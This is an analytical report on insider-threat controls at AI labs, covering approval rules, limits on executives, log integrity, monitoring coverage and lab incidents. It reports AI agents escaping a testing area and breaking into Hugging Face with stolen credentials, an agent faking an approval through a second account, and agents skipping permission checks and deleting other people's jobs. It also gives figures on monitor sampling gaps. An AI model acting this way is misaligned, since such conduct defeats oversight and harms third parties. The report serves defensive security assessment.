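Six guards are useless in Sagan's version but excellent in Bunn's, which uses multiplication. Bunn considered his version more plausible because many sites use large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think guards become useless after the first handful. He also noted that a larger force makes a two-person rule possible and can cope better with one traitor. But he added other dangers, such as tired guards and rushed background checks, and wanted sites to settle the question with mock attacks.

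Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. With disloyal guards, security fell as the force grew, especially when managers' ability to supervise it did not grow too. Neither shirking nor overconfidence reduced security on its own, but shirking wasted effort and worsened the damage from disloyal guards, and overconfidence left the system with little margin. In an earlier version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan explains that the result on shirking holds as long as each guard's effectiveness never approaches zero. Sagan's example assumes it reaches zero, so the simulation doesn't settle their disagreement about shirking.

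Other critics thought Sagan had overstated the dangers of redundancy, or doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard often can't do the job alone. By 2014 Sagan and Bunn agreed on the practical advice, and told managers not to assume that adding guards automatically increases security.

When an AI lab adds approvers, the risk depends on whether any one of them can approve a request or all of them must. If any one can, each added person is another whom a thief could recruit. Requiring an additional approval avoids that danger, since a disloyal approver can't open the weights alone, but it encourages shirking. If one careful reviewer misses 20 per cent of bad requests, two reviewers who each relax until they miss 40 per cent still miss only 16 per cent together. They do worse than the careful reviewer only if each misses more than about 45 per cent. The Sydney results suggest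 that attention could fall that far when checking becomes routine.

Overconfidence is harder to measure, but a lab can watch for it. The warning sign would be giving more people access, or relaxing an egress limit, on the grounds that somebody has to approve each request anyway.

### Choosing between the remedies

No remedy deals with every failure. The table compares the main remedies, and its judgments are inferences from the mechanisms above, because nobody has tested them against each other at an AI lab.

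| Remedy | Helps most against | Helps little against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Collusion, and requesters who pick a friendly approver | Approvers who lack knowledge | Slower and less expert decisions |
| Rotation | Long-standing partnerships | Careless approval | More people to train and vet |
| Approver from another reporting line | Pressure from a manager | Requests from the chief executive | Less familiarity with the work |
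| Planted test requests | Careless or uninformed approval | Collusion | Staff time, and resentment if the lab punishes mistakes |
| Delayed execution | Collusion and hurried decisions | Urgent faults | Slower work |
| Automatic review after emergency use | False or unnecessary emergencies | A theft that is already complete | Reviewers' time |

Planted requests help because real abuse is rare, and approvers who expect a test every few weeks have a reason to keep reading. Labs should check how approvers reach their decisions as well as whether the decisions are right. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff identified or avoided a median of six out of eight hazards but carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the double check. The hazard results alone would not have shown that staff were skipping most of the double check.

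A delay is useful only if somebody can object during it. A lab could hold an approved export for 24 hours and notify a third person with the power to stop it. If that person catches half of the bad requests that the deferential pair in the first example approves, the share that succeed falls from 12 to 6 per cent. The delay would also give an approver who acted under threat some time to raise the alarm. It would be too long for routine repairs, so it suits rare actions such as exporting weights, replacing encryption keys or changing who may approve.

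Approvers assigned at random may not understand the work they are approving. For rare and dangerous actions, a lab can therefore require two approvals, one from a specialist outside the requester's reporting line and one from someone the system picks at random. The specialist can tell whether the request makes sense, and the requester can't arrange in advance who the other approver will be. Each should record a decision before seeing the other's, because the calculation for two independent reviewers holds only if neither follows the other.

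## Placing limits on executives and on those who run the controls

A rule that two people must approve access to the weights gives little protection against someone who can change the rule. At every lab, some employees can edit the list of approvers, alter the logs or replace the software that enforces approval, and a chief executive can dismiss an approver who refuses. A lab can divide most of these powers among its staff, but not the chief executive's power over the staff, so a check on chief executives requires someone they can't dismiss.

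### What each role can override

Security administrators run the controls. Depending on how a lab divides the work, one of them may be able to add an approver, extend a permission, silence an alert or shorten the time the lab keeps its logs. Privileged engineers maintain the machines that the controls run on. An engineer who can install software on the approval server can make it skip the second approval without changing the official list of approvers. A chief executive may have no technical access, but can order administrators and engineers to use theirs.

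| Role | What the person can override | What usually stays out of reach | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security administrator | Approver lists, permissions, alerts and logs | Copies of the logs on a system that another team runs | A second person's approval for every change to the controls |
| Privileged engineer | Software and machines that enforce the rules | Records and keys on machines the engineer can't reach | Signed software, and regular comparison of running code with approved code |
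| Chief executive | Staff, budgets and policies | People and keys outside the company | Consent from a body that the chief executive doesn't appoint |

The easiest route to the weights determines how many insiders a theft requires. Suppose three of five key holders must approve an export of the weights. A thief who recruits key holders needs three of them, but an administrator who can replace the key holders can act alone. If the lab closes the administrator's route but two engineers can still install altered approval software, the minimum rises only to two. Changing a rule should therefore take at least as many people as the rule requires.

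Dismissals can also weaken a quorum. If the rule requires approval from a majority of current holders, five holders means three approvals. If the chief executive dismisses two reluctant holders, only two of the remaining three need to approve. A lab can avoid this by fixing the number of approvals at three, however many holders remain. To get around this, the chief executive would have to appoint friendlier replacements, so the lab can also require an outside body's consent to each appointment and a waiting period before the new holder may approve anything. The security team can still cut off a suspected thief at once, because removing a holder no longer lowers the quorum.

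### The recommendation to bind the chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses this problem for a stage at which AI largely automates AI research. Anthropic will consider this stage reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason.

The safety argument that Anthropic recommends for that stage has to cover even malicious insiders with the most access. It must address theft, unauthorised changes to models, and internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, including models without guardrails. Anthropic expects this to require a usage policy for staff, with compartments, controls or monitoring to stop people from getting around it. These should restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", along with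 the most privileged engineers.

This is advice to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't follow such advice unilaterally and unconditionally because, if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. That reasoning is persuasive for burdensome measures, such as a long pause or protection against state hackers, but much weaker for restraints on a company's own chief executive. Requiring a second approval whenever the chief executive uses a guardrail-free model would hardly slow the company's research, although tightly compartmentalizing access for all its senior engineers might.

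Anthropic makes conditional promises about models at this stage. If it has one, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument of the kind it recommends and delay development as needed. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply and will have to use its judgment, and the chief executive would presumably be among the people deciding.

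The chief executive can't delete the recommendation alone. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect members of the board, but the trust can't veto changes. Karnofsky notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has always been able to revise the policy, even though readers could easily get the impression that it was binding.

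### Comprehensive logs and who controls them

Anthropic's own plan for the same stage, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to have AI search the logs of all critical AI development. The AI would look for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders, and training data or methods that conflict with Claude's constitution, the public document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Checking training against the constitution could help against secret loyalties, because training a model to serve an executive would conflict with the constitution, which doesn't provide for it.

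Some evidence suggests that automated monitoring can catch serious misconduct by AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing area and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than live monitoring, because the people who built the monitors already knew what had happened. It is also weak evidence that monitors would catch a human insider who knows what they look for.

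Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who will control the logs or the AI that searches them. Control includes deciding which activities to record, deleting entries, writing the AI's instructions, receiving its alerts and closing an alert as harmless. Any one of these powers might be enough to hide abuse. For example, an administrator who can't delete entries could still tell the AI to ignore a certain account.

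A lab can give these powers to different people. One team could store the logs, another could write the searches, and auditors who report to the board could receive every alert directly, including those that the security team has closed. An alert about an executive should go to independent board members and the security team at the same time, since the security team's head probably reports to that executive.

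The lab can also make secret edits detectable by linking each log entry to the one before it. Here is a toy version with three entries, written as the numbers 14, 27 and 5. Start from zero. At each entry, multiply the previous fingerprint by 3, add the entry and keep the last two digits:

- 3 × 0 + 14 = 14
- 3 × 14 + 27 = 69
- 3 × 69 + 5 = 212, which becomes 12

If somebody later changes the second entry from 27 to 20, the final fingerprint becomes 91. An outsider who wrote down the original fingerprint, 12, will know that the log has changed without having seen any of it. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256 and might send the outsider a new fingerprint every hour. An administrator could then rewrite at most the last hour of entries unnoticed. The outsider would hold only a list of meaningless numbers, so a spy would gain almost nothing by stealing it.

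Linked log entries don't reveal events that were never recorded. If an engineer switches off logging for ten minutes, the remaining entries will still be consistent with each other. Each machine should therefore send a regular signal even when it has nothing to report, and a gap in the signal should alert people outside the engineer's team.

The people who control a lab's logs could use them to hunt for critics of the chief executive. The lab can make this harder by recording searches of the logs, keeping its reporting channel out of the logging system, and requiring approval from someone outside management before anyone searches for a named employee.

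### Staff readers and the powers of Anthropic's trust

People who read the full reasoning behind a decision can object to it. At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the company's unredacted risk reports, but this group could become a smaller share of the workforce as the company grows. Two hundred people would be 10 per cent of a company of 2,000 and 2 per cent of a company of 10,000.

The policy doesn't specify how Anthropic chooses the 200. If managers choose, they could leave out the people most likely to object. Choosing by role would be safer, perhaps with some places filled by lottery among employees with the right clearance.

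The trust gained its powers over outside review on 29 April 2026. It can request a review of all or part of a risk report, and Anthropic has promised to carry out the review, either publicly or privately. The trust must approve the reviewers. Even without a request, Anthropic must arrange a review when a report covers a model at the automated-research stage and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that the redactions meet that second condition, so an executive can't prevent the review by disagreeing.

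Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They may publish criticism of the company's conduct if they don't reveal its confidential information. Anthropic allows different reviewers to read different sections, as long as someone reads each one. This limits what one dishonest reviewer could leak, but it may also mean that no outsider reads the whole argument.

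The timing makes outside review a weaker check. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report, then send it to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can arrive after the company has decided to go ahead. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those created by other developers.

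A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but it does not assess whether the company's decisions were sound.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides decisions among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards for powerful models. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. This makes it harder for executives to ignore advice unnoticed, but they still make the decisions, and the advisers work for them.

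In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. One risk it covers is loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer's controls. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework remains the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

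Google DeepMind's rules appear in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version raises protection against misuse to Security Level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. The commentary welcomes the higher standard but calls the new governance section thin, and notes that the framework still relies on Google's own judgment with little outside accountability.

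Of the three companies, Anthropic has gone furthest in its published documents, which name the chief executive as someone the controls should restrain and give trustees a say over outside review. The companies' actual practices are much harder to compare from their documents. A company with a vague framework could have strict internal controls, and Anthropic's clause about the chief executive isn't yet in force.

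### Checks from outside the lab

An outside check can work even when everyone at a lab obeys the same person, but it also gives spies another target. That risk is lowest when outsiders have the power to refuse or observe, but never to access the weights by themselves.

An outside key holder is the most direct restraint. In the earlier 3-of-5 example, the total chance of corruption was about 1.1 per cent, mostly because a single event, such as an order from a shared boss, could compromise every holder. Suppose the lab also requires approval from one of two outside holders, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least one of them is corrupt is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8 per cent, so the chance that both the inside and outside groups fail is about 0.11 per cent, a tenth of the earlier figure. If each holder is available 90 per cent of the time, the lab can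 still assemble enough people about 98 per cent of the time.

Adding an outside holder helps only if their approval is required in addition to the insiders'. If the outsider just joins the pool as a sixth holder, three insiders can still act without them. Outside holders also must not take orders from the lab or depend on it for money, and they need enough information to recognise an improper request. They are therefore best suited to rare decisions, such as exporting weights, changing the approval rules or giving another person access to a guardrail-free model. Shutting a model down should never require their consent.

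Hardware can prove to an outsider which software a machine is running, through a technique called remote attestation:

1. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software as it loads.
2. An outside verifier sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number and the fingerprint together, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones.

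The random number prevents the lab from sending an old answer again. If an executive ordered an engineer to install a version of the approval software that skipped the second person's approval, the fingerprint would change and the verifier would notice. But the verifier can only check machines it knows about, and the lab could move the weights to others. Key holders can stop those machines from decrypting the weights by releasing the key only to machines that have passed the check, although this doesn't help with copies that are already unencrypted. Attestation also can't show that approved software is harmless, and current chips may not withstand someone who can physically open them.

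External reviewers can judge things that a key holder or chip can't, such as whether a lab's safety argument makes sense, but they need real access to do so. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, after seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public. A reviewer whom the lab selects and can drop has a reason to be lenient. At Anthropic, the trust approves reviewers, which reduces this problem. A fixed contract that the lab can't cancel over an unwelcome report would reduce it further.

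Government evaluators can have a legal right of entry, so a chief executive can't shut them out by ending a contract. They may also inspect several labs and notice when one falls behind the others. However, a government could itself want to misuse the model, a possibility that Forethought's argument about concentrated power allows for. Evaluators should therefore answer to more than one branch of government, and they should be allowed to inspect the model but not to direct how the lab uses it.

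Protected reporting channels use people who already have access, so they add the least burden. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously to a choice of recipients. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, who may also sit on the board. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that added channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

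All of these checks add people or systems that an outsider could attack. The table lists possible ways to reduce what the attacker would gain.

| Outside check | What an attacker could gain | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Key holder | A share of the key, or the power to block work by destroying it | Make the share useless without the insiders, and appoint a second outside holder |
| Hardware proof | A verifier that accepts altered software | Use two verifiers, and give neither a login to the lab's systems |
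| External reviewer | Secrets from unredacted reports | Have reviewers read on the lab's own machines, with no copies leaving |
| Government evaluator | Findings about several labs in one place | Keep weights and detailed findings at each lab |
| Reporting channel | Names of employees who complained, and the secrets in their complaints | Take a short first report without technical details, and hear the rest in a secure room |

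An evaluator with an ordinary employee account is an insider and needs the same approvals, expiry times and egress limits as any other insider. The lab shouldn't use those limits to hide evidence, so the evaluator should be able to report publicly that the lab refused a request.

### The law on insiders and internal use

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the most specific American law on these questions. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties", and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Companies must also assess those internal risks and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services,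 normally every three months.

SB 53 doesn't prescribe two-party control or any particular restraint on executives. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic handles its legal obligations in separate documents, so its recommendation on chief executives doesn't become enforceable just because it appears in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

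The law's reporting rules reach executives more directly. Large developers must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous channel for internal reports, and must share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. SB 53 also protects those employees when they warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger, but not when they warn an outside evaluator such as METR.

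The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must count insiders among the threats they protect against. The chapter's measures include background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights, and checks for tampering in training data. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks. METR (2025) drew on the chapter for a template that labs can adapt, with separate headings for security measures and their effectiveness.

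Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that one of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. An approval rule for releases doesn't by itself restrain executives who use a model only inside the company.

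Williams and Freund point out that the companies' own frameworks were a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A non-binding recommendation could therefore still influence later laws.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows that outsiders can find it hard to tell a security measure from the removal of a critic. The company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni shortly before 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

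OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons. Constantin adds that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

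In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The letter says policies for the investigation were still being written while it was under way. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

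Wang said she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She said messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and disappearing messages leave investigators with little to examine. But many people use them for ordinary privacy, and using them doesn't by itself show that anyone shared a secret. The researchers' explanations are detailed, but OpenAI hasn't released the findings needed to check them.

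The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Korbak and colleagues warned that people who don't know what is allowed will stop raising concerns or working closely with outside evaluators. That would weaken two checks that OpenAI has promised to strengthen. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly committed on 12 September to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

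Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the employees reported the problem to people who had a reason not to slow down.

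Some precautions would help regardless of which account is true. Access to another person's email should expire automatically, so that nobody has to rely on IT to remove it. A lab can give staff an approved channel for talking to outside evaluators, with written rules and a record that both sides keep. Employees would then know what they may share, and investigators would have less need to search personal phones.

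When a lab suspects an employee who audits its models or works with its reviewers, it can suspend their access immediately but let a board committee that excludes the executives involved decide whether to dismiss them. The committee would need to see the evidence and hear the employee's reply. This protects the lab's secrets during the investigation without letting executives decide alone whether to remove the people who check their work.

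## Testing whether the controls hold against a lab's own staff

An administrator who can edit the list of approvers can single-handedly defeat a rule requiring three approvals. An assessor can look for gaps like this by working out the fewest people needed to carry out each abuse, then asking testers to attempt it from inside the lab. The assessor can also use the lab's records, though several of the usual figures can make controls look stronger than they are.

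### Finding the smallest coalition

Finding the smallest coalition, the fewest people who could carry out an abuse unstopped, takes five steps:

1. List the abuses, each as a finished act. "Weight theft" is too vague to test, while "a full copy of the newest weights reaches a machine outside the lab" is specific enough.
2. Map every route to each abuse. The written policy describes only the intended route, so ask engineers which people and programs can read or change the weights, the data and the code. Include backups, test copies, emergency access and changes to the controls themselves.
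3. For each step on a route, name everyone who could do it, including people who could give themselves the permission.
4. Find the smallest group that can complete every step. Anyone who would notice in time and stop the group has to be in it, unless the group can get around them.
5. Take the lowest number across all the routes to that abuse, since a thief needs only one of them.

A route with three steps may need only one person if that person can do all three. Assessors also have to count people rather than accounts. rud.is describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent hid malware in a bug fix for a real open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to fake an approval. An employee could try the same thing with a spare service account or an AI agent that has its own login.

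Executives complicate the count. If a chief executive orders an administrator to add an approver, two people act but perhaps only one knows why. The assessor should record both the number of people who act and the number who know why, and rely on the lower number unless there is good reason to think the administrator would refuse the order.

### An invented lab with a powerful administrator

At Merrow, an invented lab, any of the 40 researchers can request access to the weights, and three of nine approvers must agree. Nobody may approve their own request, so the official route takes four people. But each of Merrow's four administrators can create accounts and edit the approver list alone. An administrator could create three accounts, make them approvers, request access and approve the request from each account, and the log would show four names.

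| Route to a copy of the weights | Who has to take part | Smallest coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal request | One researcher and three approvers | 4 |
| Edited approver list | One administrator | 1 |
| Altered approval software | Two platform engineers, one to write the change and one to approve it | 2 |
| Restored backup | One backup operator and one holder of the backup key | 2 |
| Emergency access | One on-call engineer and one duty manager | 2 |

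Merrow's result for copying weights is one. Adding a fourth approver would change nothing, because the administrator would just create another account.

Suppose Merrow delays every change to the approver list by 72 hours and immediately alerts a reviewer outside the administrators' team, who can cancel the change. Either measure would be much less effective without the other.

| Control on the approver list | Smallest coalition for this route | Reason |
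|---|---|---|
| Delay only | 1 | The administrator waits three days |
| Alert only | 1 | The administrator may have a copy before the reviewer responds |
| Delay, with an alert to the administrators' own inbox | 1 | The administrator can delete the alert |
| Delay, with an alert to an independent reviewer | 2 | The reviewer has to join in |

An alert without a delay could still be enough if a low egress limit makes copying take weeks. Even a control with both an alert and a delay fails if an administrator can switch off the alert or shorten the delay, so changes to those settings need the same protection.

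Merrow's overall result rises from one to two rather than to four, because the software, backup and emergency routes still need only two people each.

The count of two also assumes that the reviewer reads every alert. Suppose each employee has an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least one of the four administrators is corrupt is about 3.9 per cent, and the chance that both an administrator and the reviewer are corrupt is about 0.04 per cent. If an honest reviewer misses one alert in ten, the chance that a corrupt administrator makes a change without being caught is about 0.4 per cent, ten times higher. Merrow can prevent this by cancelling any change that the reviewer doesn't confirm, although legitimate changes will then sometimes lapse while the reviewer is on holiday.

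Merrow can use the same assumption to choose what to fix next. If it has 20 platform engineers, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 1.7 per cent, so the software route now deserves more attention than the approver list.

None of this work affects the other two abuses. Each of the 40 researchers can question a guardrail-free model without approval, so the smallest coalition for misusing it is one person, and the chance that at least one of the 40 is corrupt is about 33 per cent. The smallest coalition for tampering with the fine-tuning data is also one, because changes don't need a second person if the engineer marks them as formatting corrections. Merrow should report all three results separately, because an average would hide the fact that one person can still commit either of these two abuses alone.

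### Exercises from five starting positions

The map of routes depends on what people told the assessor, and engineers forget things. Exercises can reveal routes that nobody mentioned. A test of insider controls has to begin with the access a real insider would have, whereas ordinary security tests often begin outside the network.

| Starting position | What the tester receives | Task |
|---|---|---|
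| Contractor | A vendor's account and laptop | Reach a model outside the assigned work |
| Researcher | An ordinary research account | Use a guardrail-free model for an unapproved purpose |
| Infrastructure administrator | Power to create accounts, restart servers and restore backups | Copy dummy weights without an approver |
| Security engineer | Access to alerts and logs, and knowledge of the decoys | Hide a planted breach from everyone else |
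| Executive | No technical access, but real authority over staff | Persuade somebody to skip an approval |

Dummy weights are a file of random numbers that is as large as a real model and protected in the same way. Testers should know how the controls work, because real insiders do. Someone outside the teams being tested needs to know about the exercise and be able to stop it.

The executive exercise works best when a real executive consents to it and the order comes from their real account, since staff will behave differently towards an obvious actor. The board should agree to it first. The assessor records whether the employee obeys, refuses or reports the order, and whether the report reaches anyone the executive can't dismiss. If the lab punishes employees who obey, their colleagues will learn to fear tests rather than to question executives.

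A lab that says at least three staff would have to work together to defeat its controls should let teams of two try. Their failure would be only moderate evidence for the claim. If 20 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 14 per cent, because a rate that high would produce 20 failures in a row about one time in 20. Real insiders also have years to look for a way around the controls, while testers may have two weeks.

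In a related exercise at Anthropic, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, rud.is reports. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August.

### Records to request

An assessor should ask for the underlying records as well as the lab's summary, and should choose which entries to examine.

| Record | What it helps to find | How it can mislead |
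|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates | Approvers who never say no | Most requests may deserve approval, and a refused request may succeed when somebody resubmits it |
| Approval times | Decisions too quick for anyone to have read the request | A slow approver may have been at lunch, and a quick one may have discussed the request beforehand |
| Open exceptions | Standing ways around approval | The register omits exceptions that nobody recorded |
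| Emergency uses | False or unnecessary emergencies | Few uses may mean that staff have an easier way around the rule |
| Share of activity monitored | People and systems that nobody watches | The total may leave out activity that the lab never logged |
| Time to detection | Abuses that continue for weeks | The average includes only abuses that somebody found |

To find access that matches no approved request, the assessor also needs the storage system's own list of who read the weights.

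A lab that reports how much activity it monitors needs to explain clearly what it counted. In October 2026 METR estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). "Eligible" means that the monitors could check the traffic, though they may not have checked all of it. The remaining 6 to 25 per cent would matter much more if it included the administrators' work.

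A lab's average detection time leaves out abuses it hasn't found, so the average can look best when the lab is worst at detection. Suppose a lab has found nine abuses, each after two days, and has missed a tenth that began 11 months ago. It reports an average of two days. When somebody finds the tenth, the average rises to about 35 days, although the controls haven't become worse.

When a search of a lab's records finds no misconduct by staff, there may still be misconduct in records the search left out. Anthropic had this problem when it looked for incidents caused by its AI models. In July 2026 it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where its models had got into real computer systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff identified them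 in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

The assessor should also reread a sample of the alerts that staff closed as harmless. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A detection rate that counted only the warnings raised would miss these errors.

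### Anthropic's contractor lapses

Anthropic's two risk reports of 2026 contain unusually detailed evidence about people with limited access. In February, the company rated the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The February *Risk Report* (2026) listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the protections. Classifier guards are filters that block dangerous conversations.

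When Anthropic wrote that, tens of thousands of contractors were using its models without those filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) covers the lapse, which Anthropic disclosed on 14 August. From May 2025 until April 2026, the biological filters blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors test models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

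The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of conversations that the filters would have flagged, so reviewers received none of them. An assessor who asked how many conversations had been flagged would have seen a count of zero, which would have looked reassuring.

Anthropic later used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search the contractors' messages, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, about 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the safeguard tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse raised real-world risk.

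The review is reasonably good evidence that few ordinary contractors misused the models. It is weaker evidence about people hired to test safeguards, because staff read only about 8 per cent of the testers' flagged transcripts and dangerous requests were part of the testers' job. Anthropic said that a malicious person could have obtained such a role. An assessor concerned with insiders would also ask who read the 757 transcripts from the company's own teams.

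In a separate lapse, a few contractors exploited a flaw in one of the platforms to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes, and closed the route the same day.

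Anthropic reported that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into its core networks. It responded quickly, within 90 minutes of the tip, but detection took weeks, and the first warning didn't come from its own monitoring. An exercise that started with a contractor's access might have found both lapses much earlier, whereas a test limited to the weights would have missed them.

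The Next Web adds that Anthropic now rates the February risk as low rather than very low, because its earlier assessment had not considered the contractors' platforms. The company also said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist. An assessor can learn as much from the omission as from the incident, since nobody can identify the smallest coalition for a system that the assessment leaves out.

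### Gaps in the monitoring of staff

Anthropic uses automated monitors to check much of its employees' AI use after it happens. One monitor reads only what the model writes, while another also reads the employee's instructions. The table uses the rates that rud.is took from the August report.

| Internal AI use | Does the monitor read the instructions? | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning in common agent tools | No | All |
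| Model's reasoning in other traffic that uses tools | No | 5% |
| Actions with significant effects in common coding tools | Yes | 25% |
| Other traffic that uses tools | Yes | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Yes | 0.02%, inconsistently |

To catch a dishonest employee, a monitor usually needs to know what the employee asked for, but none of the monitors that read instructions checked every call. If the system samples each call independently at a rate of 0.2 per cent, a misuse that takes 50 calls has about a 10 per cent chance of having at least one checked. At a rate of 25 per cent, a misuse that takes ten calls has a 94 per cent chance. A check doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. A further automated stage removes false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week.

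Anthropic did not monitor some employees' AI use. One of them gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, using old instructions that skipped permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of other people's jobs. The employee's use wasn't logged either, so Anthropic learned of the problem only from the missing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A person quietly copying data would not have caused such obvious damage.

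By mid-July, Anthropic had added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks. On 31 August it said it had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its strongest models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, but an assessor would still need to test whether an employee could get around them on purpose.

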